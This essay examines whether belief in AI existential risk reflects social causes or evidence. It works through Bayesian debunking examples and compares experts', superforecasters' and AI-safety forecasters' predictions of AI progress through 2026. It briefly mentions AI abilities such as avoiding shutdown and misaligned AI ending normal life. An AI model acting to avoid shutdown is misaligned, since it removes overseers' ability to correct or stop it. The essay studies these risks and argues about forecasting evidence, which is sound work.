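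Superforecasters have no such stake, but a selection effect may explain some of their caution. They earned the title on short-range questions, where things usually stay as they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up to the Persuasion Tournament, reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change. A contest on such questions will favour people who expect little to change, and if it ends before a large change happens, it can't reveal the weakness of that habit.

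### When the origin of a belief matters

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is very poor evidence about a molecule, but benzene is in fact a ring. "You only believe in AI doom because you read Yudkowsky at 16" and "You only doubt it because you own shares in a chip company" are both examples of the fallacy.

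Critics argue that fear of AI can't really depend on knowledge of machine learning, because the fear is older than computers. The novelist Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. But Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that doesn't show that the Wright brothers didn't understand it. The argument works better against people who are nearly certain of doom. An old intuition about cleverer machines may be enough to make disaster seem possible, but someone who puts its probability at 95% needs strong further reasons and should be able to say what they are.

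A better kind of argument, which philosophers call a debunking argument, is that the person would have held the belief even if it were false. In the same way, a compass next to a strong magnet points the same way wherever north is. It may happen to point north, but its reading isn't evidence of where north is. Someone who notices the magnet should therefore ignore the reading rather than conclude that north lies in the opposite direction.

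Some causes of belief in AI doom, such as a salary, a circle of friends or a wish to do historic work, would attract people to the cause whether or not AI was dangerous. Hinton's change of mind was different, since it happened partly because a language model could explain jokes. If AI had stalled in 2015, he would probably still be unworried. His belief therefore depended on what AI systems could actually do, although their ability is only part of what makes them dangerous.

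The same test applies to the sceptics. An investor would dislike talk of regulation, and an audience would laugh at killer machines, even if the danger were real. But a sceptic who has studied the case and expects weaker systems to fail first and give warning has a reason that evidence could overturn.

### What a community of believers is worth as evidence

A numerical example can show the effect of a debunking argument. Suppose someone gives AI doom a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that thousands of capable people are seriously worried. They think such a community would be 90% likely to form if the danger were real and 10% likely if it were not. The community is then nine times likelier if the danger is real, so they should multiply the odds by nine, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%.

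Now suppose they read about the community's funding, friendships and recruitment, and raise their estimate of the chance that it would have formed without any real danger from 10% to 60%. The community is then only 1.5 times as likely to have formed if the danger is real (90 divided by 60), so the odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

| Chance of such a community if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | How many times likelier | Probability of doom, starting from 10% |
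|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

The social explanation removes most of the increase, but even in the bottom row the reader's estimate only falls back to 10%. To push it lower, a critic would have to show that such a community is less likely to form if the danger is real, which would be a strange claim.

The existence of so many capable sceptics is evidence too. If it is 1.5 times more likely when there is no danger than when there is, it exactly cancels the update in the third row and returns the reader to 10%. A reader who finds social causes on both sides will therefore learn little from either side's opinions and will have to look at the reasons each side gives, which social explanations don't refute.

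Someone who reached the initial 10% estimate by reading Bostrom and Carlsmith has already taken into account much of what the community knows, so the community's agreement should change their estimate less. In the extreme case, a reader who could check every step of the argument with certainty would learn nothing more about whether it is right from other people's opinions.

Nobody can measure these ratios, and they differ between groups. When a hundred people live, work and socialise together, their agreement may be worth only as much as that of a few people who formed their views independently. Researchers with no ties to the community have fewer social reasons to worry, so their concern is better evidence than their lower estimates might suggest. If nobody pays or encourages a person to think about extinction and they still give it a 5% chance, something in the argument or in their own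 work has probably persuaded them.

### Who predicted AI progress better?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the Persuasion Tournament's 172 questions were known. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
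|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

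The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Few questions had resolved, and many of those were about other subjects, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. The tournament therefore doesn't yet show whether more accurate forecasters are more or less worried.

Experts are not necessarily concerned about AI, however, so Epoch AI's survey of 421 forecasters, most of them worried about AI, is a better test of how well concerned people forecast. They predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, their median forecast was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on a set of open-ended research problems. They overestimated the best score on one software engineering test (88% against 81%) and underestimated scores on tests of computer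 use and hacking.

They did worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who worry about AI may overestimate how much others think about it. The survey shows that concerned people can predict AI progress well, but not that sceptics would have done worse, because no group of sceptics answered the same questions.

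The forecasts for 2026 missed by more. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from AI company leaders.

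*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that this would happen much sooner, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

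Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and belongs to the community whose expectations the results support, but he includes some of his own embarrassing forecasts, such as a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by December 2027. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Those who expected slow change have so far been right about the economy, although they underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

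The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the other groups in LEAP. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same participants rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's barely moved. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. If their earlier doubts had come only from habit or group loyalty, they would probably have kept them longer.

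### The disappointment over GPT-5

Events in 2025 also tested whether evidence could change the concerned side's views. Early that year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, many people came to expect human-level AI within a few years. Wiblin (2026) recalls that the mood had reversed by the second half of the year, and that expected timelines ended up longer than before those models appeared. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, was that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think, and companies couldn't keep increasing thinking time at the same rate without many more chips.

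Another reason was GPT-5, which disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in August 2025 after enormous publicity. Marcus (2025) called its arrival "late and underwhelming", and a colleague who shared the article had seen many people telling Marcus he had been right. Sacks declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Krishnan said the idea that human-level AI was imminent had been "effectively proven wrong" by events.

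Members of the community replied that people had expected the wrong thing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* argued that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was never realistic, because OpenAI had been releasing improvements all along. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz admitted disappointment, blamed the hype and the name, and pointed out that progress was still on trend. A critic might expect excuses like these from any group whose prophecy had just failed.

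In this case, the measurements supported the excuses. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks how long a software task can be (in hours of human work) before AI fails at it half the time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than usual in the year when officials said the story was over.

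It was still slower than the post's author had thought plausible, so the author lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research from about 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by 2033. Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, and most of them had also lengthened their timelines slightly. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time."

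None of this made them less committed to the cause. Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence". Carlsmith had already written in 2021 that the main arguments don't depend on superintelligence arriving by a particular time, so Russell doesn't seem to be changing the doctrine because a predicted date has passed. His reply is fair as long as people apply it consistently, which means they can't treat fast progress as alarming but slow progress as irrelevant. Suppose someone puts doom at 20% and thinks fast and slow progress equally likely. If fast progress would raise their estimate to 25%, slow progress has to lower it to 15%, because the two results must average 20%.

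### The faster progress of 2026

The forecasts shortened again in 2026. The clearest record comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario and publishes its members' estimates several times a year.

| Date | What AI would be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Match human abilities in general | 2027 was the most likely single year |
| February 2026 | Automate coding | Daniel Kokotajlo: 2029. Eli Lifland: early 2030s |
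| April 2026 | Automate coding | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

The first row has caused confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the path they thought most likely, but the most likely year can be earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is their most likely year even though their median is later. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this in November 2025, when many readers thought the scenario had already failed.

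Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. By July their preliminary estimate was 75%. They were grading their own work, and they disclosed an error in one of their original graphs. Even so, the scenario, which many people thought absurd, was off by a smaller factor than most of the cautious forecasts.

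The large change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

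Their largest piece of evidence was METR's report, and METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the lower end, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. But several simpler methods the group tried, such as extending the recent trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Some members of the community thought others were overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people had begun to expect superintelligence that year. He also thought they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the pace of their internal work. If he was right, many of them had been waiting to hear it from a source they trusted.

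Over these two years, the community's timelines lengthened after a disappointment and shortened after a surprise, which shows that they respond to evidence. If social pressure alone had kept these beliefs in place, they would have moved less, or in only one direction. But so many people revised their timelines together that some were probably following others, and the November revisions drew heavily on the same report.

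### From capabilities to extinction

A good record of predicting AI's abilities is only partial evidence of being right about doom, because the two sides disagree mainly about what happens once AI is very capable. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If only AI that capable could cause an existential catastrophe, the median sceptic in effect gave it a 0.13% chance of doing so once it existed (0.12% divided by 0.90), and the median for the concerned group was in effect 23% (20% divided by 0.88). The two sides would therefore remain about as far apart even if they were certain such AI would arrive.

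How fast AI advances matters more. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was five times as likely by 2100 if AI advanced rapidly as if it advanced slowly. Sceptics who relied on having centuries to adapt should therefore be more worried after 2026 than before. How much more depends on their reasons for doubt, since faster progress doesn't show that an AI system would want to harm anyone.

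Some of the forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were more directly about danger. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They gave a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown, and it did that too. Both are still ratings of what a model could do. The first also concerns people misusing AI, whereas the doom argument is about AI acting against people.

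The later steps of the argument depend heavily on politics and institutions, which the same forecasters have found much harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares Kokotajlo's successes with his failures. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would lead to models that write out their reasoning and then to agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, but neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI efforts by mid-2026, but the country's leading AI companies still compete.

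Nardo thinks forecasters did well on technology because they extended straight lines on graphs and took the result seriously even when it sounded like science fiction. They have no such line for whether the United States and China will negotiate or how the public will respond to a serious accident. Selection also skews the record. Kokotajlo is well known partly because his 2021 essay turned out well, and readers seldom hear of people whose scenarios from that year were wrong.

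Survival so far is weak evidence for either side. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance of catastrophe between 2023 and 2100, spread evenly over the period. They would have given humanity about a 99% chance of getting through the first three years, and the sceptics were only slightly more confident.

Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test, but they can still take many years to show who is right. Buck Shlegeris gave a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. If that hasn't happened by November 2027, the result will favour a sceptic who put the chance at zero by only 1.25 to one. It would take ten such 20% forecasts in a row, each followed by an uneventful year, to favour the sceptic by about nine to one.
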